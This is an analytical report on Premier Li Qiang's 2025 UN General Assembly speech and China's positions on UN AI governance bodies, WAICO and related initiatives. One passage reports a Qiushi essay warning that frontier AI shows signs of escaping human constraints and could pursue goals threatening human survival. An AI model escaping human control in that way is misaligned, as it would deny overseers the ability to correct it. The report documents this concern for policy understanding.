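# Li Qiang's September 2025 address to the UN General Assembly and China's position on AI governance at the UN

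## Why did Li Qiang speak for China, and what was his argument?

On 26 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang spoke for China in the general debate of the United Nations General Assembly, where member states set out their views each year. He spent most of his speech on the UN itself, which turned 80 that year, and on who should write the rules of international affairs. He spent a few sentences on artificial intelligence (AI).

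In July, two months before the speech, Li had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that 29 countries founded a year later. In August the General Assembly had created two AI bodies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is an annual meeting of governments and other participants on non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence each year without prescribing policy. China was therefore promoting its own new organisation while its premier defended the UN in New York. Li mentioned WAICO in the speech as an example of China acting responsibly.

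### The premier's job and the weight of a speech

Li, born in 1959, became premier in March 2023. The premier heads China's government and ranks second in the leadership, below Xi Jinping, the president and general secretary of the Communist Party. In *China's No. 2 leader, in debut of sorts on world stage*, the Associated Press (AP) noted that Li often oversees the economy and called him a loyalist, unlike the previous premier, whom Xi had sidelined. A longer AP profile, published before the speech and carried by Newsday (2025), reported that Li ran Shanghai during a two-month COVID-19 lockdown that paralysed the city and sparked protests, but was still promoted. Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore saw this as a sign of how much loyalty counts under Xi. Wu also cautioned that Li's growing prominence did not mean power had shifted. He said Xi "is just asking people to do things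 on his behalf" and has not changed the power structure.

That week's events in New York support Wu's view. Li made a significant announcement on 23 September that China would stop seeking the advantages that developing countries get in global trade talks. But Xi kept the climate announcement for himself and delivered it by video the next day.

UNRIC's *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026) explains that states take turns delivering speeches in the general debate and have a right of reply. The debate does not lead to a decision. The speaking order depends partly on the speaker's rank, according to UN News (2024), but all speakers have the same voluntary limit of 15 minutes.

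Li could, in principle, have bound China by what he said at the General Assembly. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN's body of legal experts, adopted principles on when a state's public declaration creates a legal duty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can make such declarations, aloud or in writing. The speaker must show an intention to be bound and use clear and specific terms, and if the scope is in doubt, the declaration is read narrowly. It puts no duty on other states unless they clearly accept it. In the best-known precedent, France's foreign minister told the General Assembly in September 1974 that his country would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice relied on a series of such French statements when it ruled that France was legally bound to stop.

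Very little of Li's speech consists of commitments. Roughly the first half is history and diagnosis, and the rest is mostly appeals to all states and accounts of what China has already done. A promise of $10 million for a development fund comes closest to a commitment, but China still had to set up the fund with the UN.

### Did Li speak "in place of Xi"?

Press accounts often put it this way, and the description is half right. The UN publishes texts and videos of the speeches, such as the United Nations (2017) summary and the recordings titled *China* (2018) and *China* (2019). Together with the Chinese texts and press reports they give this list:

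| Year | Speaker for China | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Xi Jinping | President |
| 2016 | Li Keqiang | Premier |
| 2017–2019 | Wang Yi | Foreign minister |
| 2020–2021 | Xi Jinping, by video | President |
| 2022 | Wang Yi | Foreign minister |
| 2023 | Han Zheng | Vice president |
| 2024 | Wang Yi | Foreign minister |
| 2025 | Li Qiang | Premier |
| 2026 | Han Zheng | Vice president |

Wang gave five of the ten speeches before Li Qiang's, and Xi gave three. The last premier to speak before Li Qiang was Li Keqiang, on 21 September 2016 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016). Wang would ordinarily have given the speech, so sending the premier was a step up in rank.

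But 2025 was the UN's 80th anniversary. Xi had come in person for the 70th and spoken by video for the 75th, so he would have been expected to speak again, as AP pointed out beforehand. Sending Li was a step down from that pattern. Oddly, the UN billed Wang as "Special Representative of President Xi Jinping" in a 2024 recording titled *China* (2024), while the published text of Li's speech gives him only his own office.

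Chinese officials gave no reason for sending Li instead of Xi. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on September 19, 2025* announced the trip and said Li would explain China's view of the world and present Xi's newest proposal, the Global Governance Initiative. The explanations for Xi's absence are guesses by outsiders. AP mentioned the trade talks with Washington, in which an early meeting with President Donald Trump would have had little to show. It also noted that Xi had delegated trips before, with Li standing in for him at the G20 summit in 2023 and the BRICS summit in 2025. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute suspected that Xi, then 72, was saving his energy.

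The main steps from the WAICO proposal to the speech were these:

- 26 July 2025: Li opens the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposes WAICO.
- August: The General Assembly sets up the Dialogue and the Panel.
- 1 September: Xi proposes the Global Governance Initiative in Tianjin.
- 19 September: The foreign ministry announces Li's trip.
- 22 September: Li lands in New York, as China's State Council (2025) reported.
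- 23 September: Li addresses a meeting on development and announces a programme for applying AI abroad; Trump attacks multilateral institutions in his own UN speech.
- 24 September: Xi commits China by video to cutting emissions by 7 to 10 percent by 2035.
- 25 September: The UN launches the Dialogue, and Li meets American businesspeople and scholars.
- 26 September: Li speaks in the general debate.

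### Three lessons and four areas of action

The government's English version of the speech, Li's *Full text* (2025), opens with the victory over fascism and the founding of the UN. Li drew three lessons from the 80 years since: people everywhere want peace and development above all; countries advance when they cooperate, as states with different social systems did in the Second World War; and the international community must value fairness and justice, because a world in which "might dictates right" slides back into bloodshed. He credited the UN-centred order with "overall peace" and unprecedented prosperity. He also counted the Cold War, rather generously, among the troubles that countries got through "by staying connected and working together".

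Li then said that unilateralism and a "Cold War mentality" had returned and that humanity stood at a crossroads. He asked four rhetorical questions, including how anyone could stay "silent and submissive" in the face of hegemonism and bullying. He presented Xi's initiatives as the solution and turned to four areas of action. In each, he said what all states should do and then cited China's record.

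On security, he asked states to settle disputes by dialogue and to respect one another's "legitimate security concerns". He said China supplies more peacekeepers than any other permanent member of the Security Council and pays the second-largest share of the peacekeeping budget. That year China had also founded the International Organization for Mediation with more than 30 countries, another new international body it was promoting alongside WAICO.

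Li blamed tariffs and trade barriers for much of the world's economic weakness. He cited China's own average tariff of 7.3 percent and its roughly 30 percent contribution to global growth.

His third area was relations among civilizations. He rejected any claim that one civilization is superior to others and promised cultural programmes for developing countries. His last area was emerging challenges. He began with climate change, then said he wanted better rules sooner for AI, network communications and biomanufacturing.

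The order is deliberate. Security, growth and civilizations match the Global Security, Development and Civilization Initiatives that Xi had launched in earlier years. The emerging challenges are largely fields where Chinese officials say the world lacks rules, and China had the most room to propose something new in them.

Much of Li's vocabulary was old, including two expressions that Wang Yi had used before him. Wang told the Assembly in 2024 that humanity was at "a critical crossroad", according to the United Nations summary of his speech. UN News' *At UN, Foreign Minister Wang Yi sees 'hope' in turbulent times* recorded that he spoke of "turbulence and transformation" in 2022.

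### What Li meant by multilateralism, and whom he criticised

Li used "true multilateralism" in a narrower sense than the usual diplomatic one, in which many states deal with a problem together. He tied it to the equal treatment of all countries, "big or small", and at the end of the speech he called for a stronger UN in which developing countries have more say. On this view, like-minded states that write rules among themselves are not practising true multilateralism, however many of them there are. Li's complaints about "camp-based confrontation" and "ideology-based circles" follow from the same idea, and both phrases fit American alliances fairly well.

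Li never named the United States, but AP noted that Chinese officials have for decades used "hegemonists" as a synonym for it. In *Premier Li Qiang touts China's global vision at UN, slams US isolationism*, Mark Magnier of the *South China Morning Post* also described "pointed swipes" at Washington. In the autumn of 2025, the complaint about tariffs was obviously aimed at the United States.

Still, the omission was deliberate. A year earlier Wang had called on the United States by name to lift its sanctions on Cuba, and had spoken at length about Taiwan. Li mentioned neither Cuba nor Taiwan. Trade talks were under way and a meeting between Xi and Trump was tentatively set for late October, so China had reason to be mild. Vice President Han Zheng was only a little blunter a year later, when he demanded that "the relevant country" stop threatening Cuba with force (Han, 2026, *Full text*).

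### The Global Governance Initiative

Xi put forward the Global Governance Initiative on 1 September 2025 at a "Shanghai Cooperation Organization Plus" meeting in Tianjin, as Beijing Review (2025), a state magazine, reported. The host organisation is a grouping of Eurasian states that includes China, Russia and India. The initiative concerns the reform of international institutions in general, and readers should not confuse it with the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's statement of principles for AI from 2023. Li named its five principles in a single sentence. The foreign ministry had explained them at length on the day of Xi's proposal, in its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025):

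1. Sovereign equality: every state, whatever its size or wealth, takes part in decisions as an equal, chooses its own social system and is free from outside interference in its domestic affairs.
2. International rule of law: the UN Charter comes first, and the same rules apply to everyone without double standards.
3. Multilateralism: all states decide global affairs together, with the UN as the core platform, and avoid "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements".
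4. A people-centred approach: governance exists for people's well-being.
5. Real results: institutions should solve actual problems, and developed countries should supply more of the resources.

The paper adds several points that Li left out or only touched on, including a list of faults in existing institutions: the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) has too few seats, states ignore the Charter and Security Council resolutions, and the work goes too slowly. The ministry named AI, cyberspace and outer space as fields with gaps in governance, and it listed AI as a priority for action, along with climate, trade and the reform of international finance. It wrote that states should make rules in such new fields "on the basis of extensive consensus". That wording favours broad agreement over speed, while Li asked in New York for rules "at a faster pace". Neither text explains how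 to reconcile the two demands.

The ministry also gave an assurance that reform does not mean overturning the present order or building "another framework outside the current international system". This assurance is the standard for judging any new Chinese-led organisation. The paper sets no targets, budget or deadlines for the initiative.

China followed up on the initiative. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), nearly 40 founding members launched a Group of Friends of Global Governance at UN headquarters on 9 December 2025, and the Chinese government included the initiative in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. A white paper followed in June 2026.

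### How the press and analysts took the speech

AP's reporter Ted Anthony found no major announcement and no specific policy news in the speech, and added that this was normal for China in that forum. Li did make some pledges, though. China would:

- give $10 million to a China-UN Global South-South Development Facility, a fund for cooperation among developing countries;
- set up a global centre for sustainable development in Shanghai with the UN Development Programme;
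- run 50 cultural cooperation programmes and 200 training courses for developing countries over five years;
- present the UN with lunar soil from the far side of the moon.

These commitments are concrete, and some are easy to check, but they are small. According to the United Nations summary, Li Keqiang promised $300 million in humanitarian aid when he spoke in 2016, and said China would raise its annual funding for UN agencies by $100 million over the 2015 level by 2020. The $10 million is a thirtieth of that humanitarian pledge. Anthony's verdict stands, and China made its larger announcements that week, on trade status and emissions, on other days.

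Anthony's sharper criticism was that China tends to use multilateralism "as a means to its own ends", as a counterweight to the United States, and often does not follow it in its own disputes. Analysts who spoke to AP for a second article, which Newsday (2025) also carried, differed over how far China's ambition goes. Olivia Cheung of King's College London saw an effort to turn a Western-dominated order into one that suits Chinese interests, with the UN at the centre because China has leverage there. Ali Wyne of the International Crisis Group doubted that China had the capacity or the desire to offer a wholesale alternative, and expected it to deepen its influence in selected areas instead. These two readings are close, since a state that gains influence inside the UN has little need to replace it, and the concept paper's assurance is compatible with both.

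Li's case is weaker on whether China follows its own principles. MERICS, a German research institute on China, observed in *UN General Assembly + TikTok + EU Chamber Position Paper* that China supports multilateral work on development and the environment but hampers it on labour and minority rights, which it regards as domestic affairs. This is selective, but it is consistent with the initiative's first principle, which bans interference. MERICS also noted that China pays its UN dues increasingly late, which is harder to reconcile with a call for a stronger UN.

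The South China Sea is the clearest conflict. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled for the Philippines in a dispute with China over maritime rights there. China's representative used the right of reply in that September's general debate to call the awards "null and void", and his successor rejected the ruling again in 2024. Chinese diplomats argue that the tribunal exceeded its authority. But by deciding for itself which rulings count, China weakens the concept paper's demand that major countries take the lead in defending international law.

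## What did Li Qiang say about AI in New York?

Li's speech in the general debate included five sentences about AI, totaling fewer than 120 words in the English version. One is in his account of China's contribution to growth, three are in his appeal on emerging challenges, and the last is in the list of Chinese achievements that follows. Three days earlier, at a meeting on development, he had spoken about AI at greater length and more warmly.

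### The three passages of 26 September

Li first mentioned AI after his figures on tariffs and growth. He said China had encouraged the sharing of advanced technologies "such as 5G and AI" and had worked with others on new sources of growth. A few sentences earlier, he had complained about countries that put up walls and barriers, so AI appears here as something China shares, in contrast to those countries.

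After discussing climate change, Li said that AI, network communications and biomanufacturing had advanced rapidly and brought "potential risks" as well as benefits. He did not name any of the risks. He asked states to improve the rules faster and cooperate more closely, guided by the principles of people-centred development, technology for good, and equitable benefits. Hardly any government would object to these principles, which forbid nothing in particular. Li also did not say which rules he wanted or who should write them.

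In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by the Stanford-based forum DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group recalled that Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety last in their remarks or give it "a dutiful nod" alongside other governance topics. Li's three sentences fit that description well.

In the last passage, Li addressed each item in the warning. For networks and biomanufacturing, he pointed to China's cooperation on cybersecurity and biosecurity. For AI, he named two Chinese proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative and WAICO, but described neither before turning to lunar soil. According to Fudan University, the October 2023 initiative calls on states to balance development with security, build consensus through dialogue, and set up an open, fair and effective governance system.

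The Chinese text, which Li (2025), in *李强总理在第80届联合国大会一般性辩论上的讲话*, sets beside the English, differs from it in three small ways:

| Subject | Official English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | "the sharing of cutting-edge technologies" | sharing the results (成果) of such technologies |
| Risk | "Along with the benefits, they also bring potential risks" | "but they have also brought quite a few (不少) potential risks" |
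| China's proposals | the Global AI Governance Initiative | the same initiative "and others" (等) |

"Results" is the narrower offer, since a country can share finished products without sharing the know-how behind them. The warning is slightly stronger in Chinese, which mentions "quite a few" risks and no benefits in the same clause. These differences look like a translator's smoothing and are not a sound basis for a theory of Chinese policy. But the stronger Chinese wording matters to anyone quoting the English as evidence that Li played down the risks.

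### What Li left out

Li did not mention the Panel, or the Dialogue that the UN had launched in New York the day before. He also said nothing about military AI, frontier models (the most capable systems at the time) or humans losing control of AI.

Li's omission of a subject is stronger evidence if he had a place for it in the speech and a reason to raise it. He had about 15 minutes for war, trade, culture and climate, and he dealt with three technologies in three sentences. Frontier models would have been out of place there, so their absence is nearly worthless as evidence. China also had policies on some of the subjects he left out. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces official concern about losing control of AI to a 2024 safety framework, which the authorities expanded in 2025, and notes that Chinese representatives at the UN have urged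 caution on military AI. Li could have raised military AI in his part on security, but he discussed no weapons technology there.

His silence on the Dialogue is more telling, because he was defending the UN and asking for AI rules a day after the UN had opened a forum on them. China did not necessarily oppose the Dialogue. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Ma spoke at the launch. The speech's structure partly explains the omission, since Li ended each area with China's own record and the Dialogue belongs to all member states. Still, he could have mentioned it in his appeal to all states. He evidently cared more about getting his listeners to connect AI governance with China's proposals.

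### The development meeting on 23 September

China hosted the earlier meeting at UN headquarters to promote the Global Development Initiative, which Xi had proposed in 2021. The audience was friendly and fairly senior. *China ready to work with all parties to implement Global Development Initiative* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, lists as attendees UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the presidents of Kazakhstan, Iraq and Angola, three prime ministers, and ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries.

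Li (2025), in *Address by Chinese Premier Li Qiang at the high-level meeting*, presented AI positively, calling AI and big data "a powerful driver of global development". In his account, the problem was that some countries block the flow of technology and others go without. He asked states to speed up technology transfer and close the AI divide, the gap between countries that can develop and use advanced AI and those that cannot. He used the word "risks" once, to describe the consequences of cutting economic ties and forming rival blocs.

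Li again named no country, but his complaint fits the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The complaint also served the interests of both China and poorer countries, which suited China's description of itself in the same speech as a "major developing country". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, wrote in 2026 that China's claim to be a developing country is "increasingly strained" as its economic power becomes harder to downplay. China is also on the advantaged side of the AI divide, despite any shortage of chips.

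Li's offers at this meeting were also more specific than anything he said about AI on 26 September. He said that over five years China would set up a fund for digital capacity-building (helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need) and start an international alliance of satellites to supply data for development. He did not say how large the fund would be. He also mentioned WAICO and announced the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative.

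### What is in the AI+ initiative, and what has come of it?

The name comes from home. A month earlier the Chinese government had released a domestic policy for spreading AI through the economy, China's State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The international version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), calls on all countries to run AI+ "campaigns" suited to their own conditions and to share what works. There are five:

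- Public well-being: AI for diagnosis, telemedicine and drug research, and for spreading good teaching more evenly.
- Technological advancement: AI that shortens research cycles and links scientific disciplines.
- Industrial application: AI in old and new industries, with stable supply chains.
- Cultural prosperity: digital preservation and restoration of cultural treasures.
- Talent cultivation: shared teaching materials, exchanges and training.

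The text has no budget, timetable or membership, and it creates no body to run the campaigns. It addresses risk in only half a sentence, a wish that development and "greater security reinforce each other". It gives governments no guidance on, for example, how to test a medical AI system before using it in a hospital.

Xinhua reported that the meeting's participants welcomed the initiative. There is little public evidence of what China has done under it, and most of that evidence comes from Chinese state media and organisations close to the state. Liu (2026) credits it with "practical partnerships" in *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*, an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led organisation, gave three examples of AI+ cooperation: a 5,300-hectare precision farming project in Mozambique that uses drones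 and China's BeiDou satellite navigation, a translation centre for South-East Asian languages, and data centres in the Chinese province of Guizhou. The farm and the translation centre are plausible examples of cooperation, but the data centres, which are in China, are less convincing. The AI+ label is broad enough to cover almost any project, including one that would have gone ahead without the initiative.

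Xi made firmer promises at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) listed the AI+ initiative among China's contributions and announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also promised centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These promises are better than anything in the initiative's text because outsiders can count them, though Xi did not present them as part of the initiative.

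Such help can also build a market. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China argued in the DigiChina forum that the popularity of China's open-source AI tools gives it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Her argument explains why China would put more effort into spreading AI than into writing rules for it. The help can still be useful to a country with no affordable alternative.

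### Li's remarks in Shanghai two months earlier

Li had spoken more plainly about the dangers of AI on 26 July 2025, when he opened that year's World AI Conference. Official accounts largely paraphrase the speech. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reports that he said technology must remain a tool that humans harness and control, however it changes. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that he also named "machine hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI as problems, and saw an urgent need for agreement on how to balance development and security.

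Most of the speech was about access. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that Li warned AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* records his three suggestions in this order: wider access, more joint innovation and stronger joint governance. He offered to share China's experience and products and to be more open with open-source technology. He also wanted a global framework to be set up early and with broad consensus.

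The Shanghai conference's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "unprecedented risks and challenges". In New York that September, Li spoke only of "potential risks". The different audience explains the milder wording better than a change in his views would. In Shanghai he addressed more than 1,000 people who had come to discuss AI, while in New York AI was a small part of a speech about the world order.

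The phrase "controlled by humans" is also too ambiguous to support strong conclusions. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS noted in the DigiChina forum that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Under the political meaning, a system that obeys its user could still count as uncontrolled.

### Han Zheng's one sentence in 2026

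A year later, Vice President Han Zheng said even less about AI than Li had. Han gave it one sentence on 26 September 2026, in the part of his speech on development. He said countries should take a people-centred approach, develop AI "for the positive and for good", narrow the digital divide and spread the benefits. He mentioned no risks. Han's *顺应发展潮流 勇担历史使命* (2026), the complete Chinese text, confirms that he asked for better rules in cyberspace, outer space and the polar regions, but not for AI. It also confirms that he did not name WAICO, which had come into being two months earlier, although he promoted a Global Governance Forum that China would host in October.

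China had not grown less worried about AI or lost interest in its new organisation, though the two General Assembly speeches alone give that impression. In July Xi had called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development". In the same speech he said that AI must always be under human control and that governments must keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati knew of no earlier case of Xi mentioning loss of control specifically in connection with AI, though she doubted that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as AI safety researchers abroad.

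Two weeks before Han spoke, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, as Rao reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise described policymakers working on some of the dangers American researchers were warning about. Han's sentence is therefore a poor guide to what Beijing thought about AI that month, though it better reflects what China wanted to discuss with the whole UN membership, which was development.

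### The warning in *Qiushi*

The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went much further on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The term usually refers to AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate, though some Chinese readers read the Chinese phrase more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Eleven days later, the journal's website republished the opening part, including this warning, as Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

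The passage on survival is one sentence in a long essay. Qing also described forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that existing law is poorly suited to. The essay cites World Bank figures on the AI divide, which show that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

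Qing proposed a cautious response. States would share tools for detecting risks, draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but start by cooperating on "low-sensitivity" matters such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing argued that geopolitical rivalry rules out a comprehensive agreement soon and that small projects can build trust, though this is an odd place to begin if human survival may be at stake.

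Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that some may take the essay for the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI down. *Qiushi* is the Party's journal, and its editors printed the warning twice, which shows that the Party allows its writers to discuss the danger in these terms. Printing it does not make it government policy. The byline gives no office, and the sentence about survival goes beyond anything in Xi's July speech, which the essay takes as its guide. Neither Li nor Han had told the General Assembly anything like it.

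## What position did China take on the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel?

China supported both UN bodies, and its diplomats have repeatedly asked them to put development first. Li Qiang mentioned neither in his speech, so the clearest statements of China's position that week came from Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, who spoke about AI at the UN on 24 and 25 September 2025. Ma welcomed the resolution governments had agreed in August, but some of what he wanted went beyond it, and he did not mention other parts.

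### What governments agreed to

Member states had decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain then led eight months of negotiations on the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

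The UN Secretary-General publishes an open call for Panel members and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. He must weigh expertise, geography and gender, and consider governments' nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a Chinese member does not formally speak for China.

The Panel's annual report reviews existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can tell governments that a safeguard is failing, for example, but not which law to pass.

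The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. Its agenda has seven items:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills in developing countries;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
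- interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Neither body covers military AI, an exclusion that became explicit only in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

The Dialogue cannot make rules. Its co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, and the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. Negotiators had planned a stronger outcome, an Assembly resolution on AI governance, but changed it to a declaration in the next draft and then dropped it, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

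Both bodies are also provisional. The Assembly "may" decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution does not settle what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

### What the Group of 77 and China wanted

China negotiated alongside the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, for which Iraq spoke in 2025. The bloc set out its position in February, in the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), and hardened it in a second G77 statement in March. It lost most of the argument about structure:

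| What the bloc asked for | What the resolution provides |
|---|---|
| Government representatives in charge of the Panel, with scientists in working groups | 40 experts who choose their own chairs |
| Power to commission new studies | Reviews of existing research |
| A separate track for governments in the Dialogue | One meeting for everyone, with a segment for senior officials |
| Policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks | A summary by the co-chairs, and consultations in 2027 |
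| No high-level review of either body | A possible decision on both at the 2027–28 review |
| Capacity-building | A place on the agenda, but no dedicated money |

The first row mattered most. The bloc's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries of scientific reports line by line. A similar AI panel would have given every government, including China's, some control over the text.

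Negotiators tried several compromises. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a March version in which the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a May plan for a 20-member appointment committee, half of it elected by states. The final text has no selection committee, as the bloc had requested in March, but it lets the Secretary-General choose the names and leaves governments only the power to approve them.

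The bloc joined the consensus anyway. In its G77 statement on the day of adoption, it said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but would not compromise on its core priorities, the first being capacity-building. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025), the European Union cared most about the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups. The EU did better on structure, while the developing countries got much of the subject matter they wanted.

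These were joint positions, so they do not show how hard China pushed for each one, but China did endorse a proposal for a Panel under government control.

### Ma's five principles for AI

Ma (2025) called the resolution "a significant step forward" at the launch of the Dialogue on 25 September (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He then applied the five principles of Xi's Global Governance Initiative to AI, some of which match the resolution more closely than others.

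On sovereign equality, Ma said that all countries have a right to develop AI and to take part in decisions about it, and that governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". The resolution supports much of this by requiring geographical balance on the Panel and one co-chair from a developing country for each body. But it does not create a right to develop AI, and states take part as states only in the Dialogue. The limit of two Panel members per nationality serves equality and restricts China as well as the United States.

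Ma's second principle was the international rule of law. He asked states to resist "overstretching" the concept of national security and to keep AI from becoming "an instrument of hegemony". This is mainly a complaint about American export controls, which the resolution does not address. Its most closely related provision is the agenda item on capacity, which covers access to AI applications and high-performance computing.

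Ma backed the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and wanted countries to gradually build a broadly supported global framework and standards. The resolution is much more modest, because it does not rank the UN above other forums, and interoperability lets countries keep different rules as long as the rules work together. Ma also did not mention companies or civil society, which the resolution includes in the Dialogue alongside governments.

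The gap is widest on the fourth principle, a people-centred approach. Ma said AI should advance civilization and let all countries share the benefits and drive their own development. The beneficiaries he described are mostly countries. He did not mention human rights, safety, transparency, accountability or human oversight, which together make up three of the seven agenda items.

Ma's last principle, real action, was close to the resolution. He promised that China would carry out the Global Digital Compact and an earlier UN resolution on AI capacity-building, and he described training China had already provided. He offered no money for the Panel or the Dialogue, although the resolution encourages states to contribute.

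The omission of rights and safety is hard to attribute to the speech's short length, because a people-centred approach was the obvious place to mention both. The omission of rights also fits the selective multilateralism that MERICS had described.

### What Ma had told the Security Council

Ma had raised these subjects a day earlier, in the Security Council's debate on 24 September. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that AI must respect "human dignity, rights and interests". He called for ethical norms and rules on accountability, and said it was essential that AI remain "under human control".

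On military AI, Ma wanted to prevent lethal autonomous weapons "that operate without human intervention". He asked all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and avoid an arms race, and warned about terrorists misusing AI. This was more specific than anything he said at the launch, but it committed China to little. A highly automated weapon would fall outside his description if a person intervened at some point. Ma also did not propose a treaty, whereas Secretary-General António Guterres asked at the same meeting for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control.

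The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), omits Ma's passage on autonomous weapons, which was the most concrete thing he said about weapons. It keeps only a general line about peaceful use, security and controllability.

China discusses military AI in other UN talks. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told one such meeting that military use of AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). This separation explains why Ma left weapons out of his speech at the launch, but not why he left out the safety of civilian AI, since governments had just created the Dialogue as the UN forum for discussing it.

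### The American rejection

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke immediately after Ma in the Security Council. He said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. He argued that broad regulation stifles innovation, encourages centralization and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as one of several "ideological fixations". He said Washington would instead export complete American AI systems and help its partners build on them.

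The following February, Kratsios (2026) was blunter in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

Kratsios's argument is weak as an objection to resolution 79/325. An annual report without recommendations and a two-day meeting do not amount to centralized control, and no state asked for a vote when the Assembly created them. His argument is stronger against the global framework and common standards that Ma wanted. A government that expects the Dialogue to grow into such a system has a reason to oppose it early.

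### Is China trying to dilute American influence?

Laura Caroli and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to blunt American leadership in AI and gain soft power. They point to Ma's attack in the Security Council on "high fences around a small yard", a common description of American technology controls. They write that norms and standards made by international consensus would dilute American influence, and note that China has invested heavily in international standards bodies, with mixed results.

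The United States leads in AI, so any process that gives every country an equal say reduces its advantage. It is harder to prove that China supports such a process for that reason, because China would probably take the same position if it simply believed what it says about equality.

CSIS also provides some evidence for a more favorable reading of China's position. Caroli and Mande found China's stance "broadly coherent with past positioning", including at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the 2025 summit in Paris. The United States, however, had changed course after endorsing international AI principles in 2019 and leading a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

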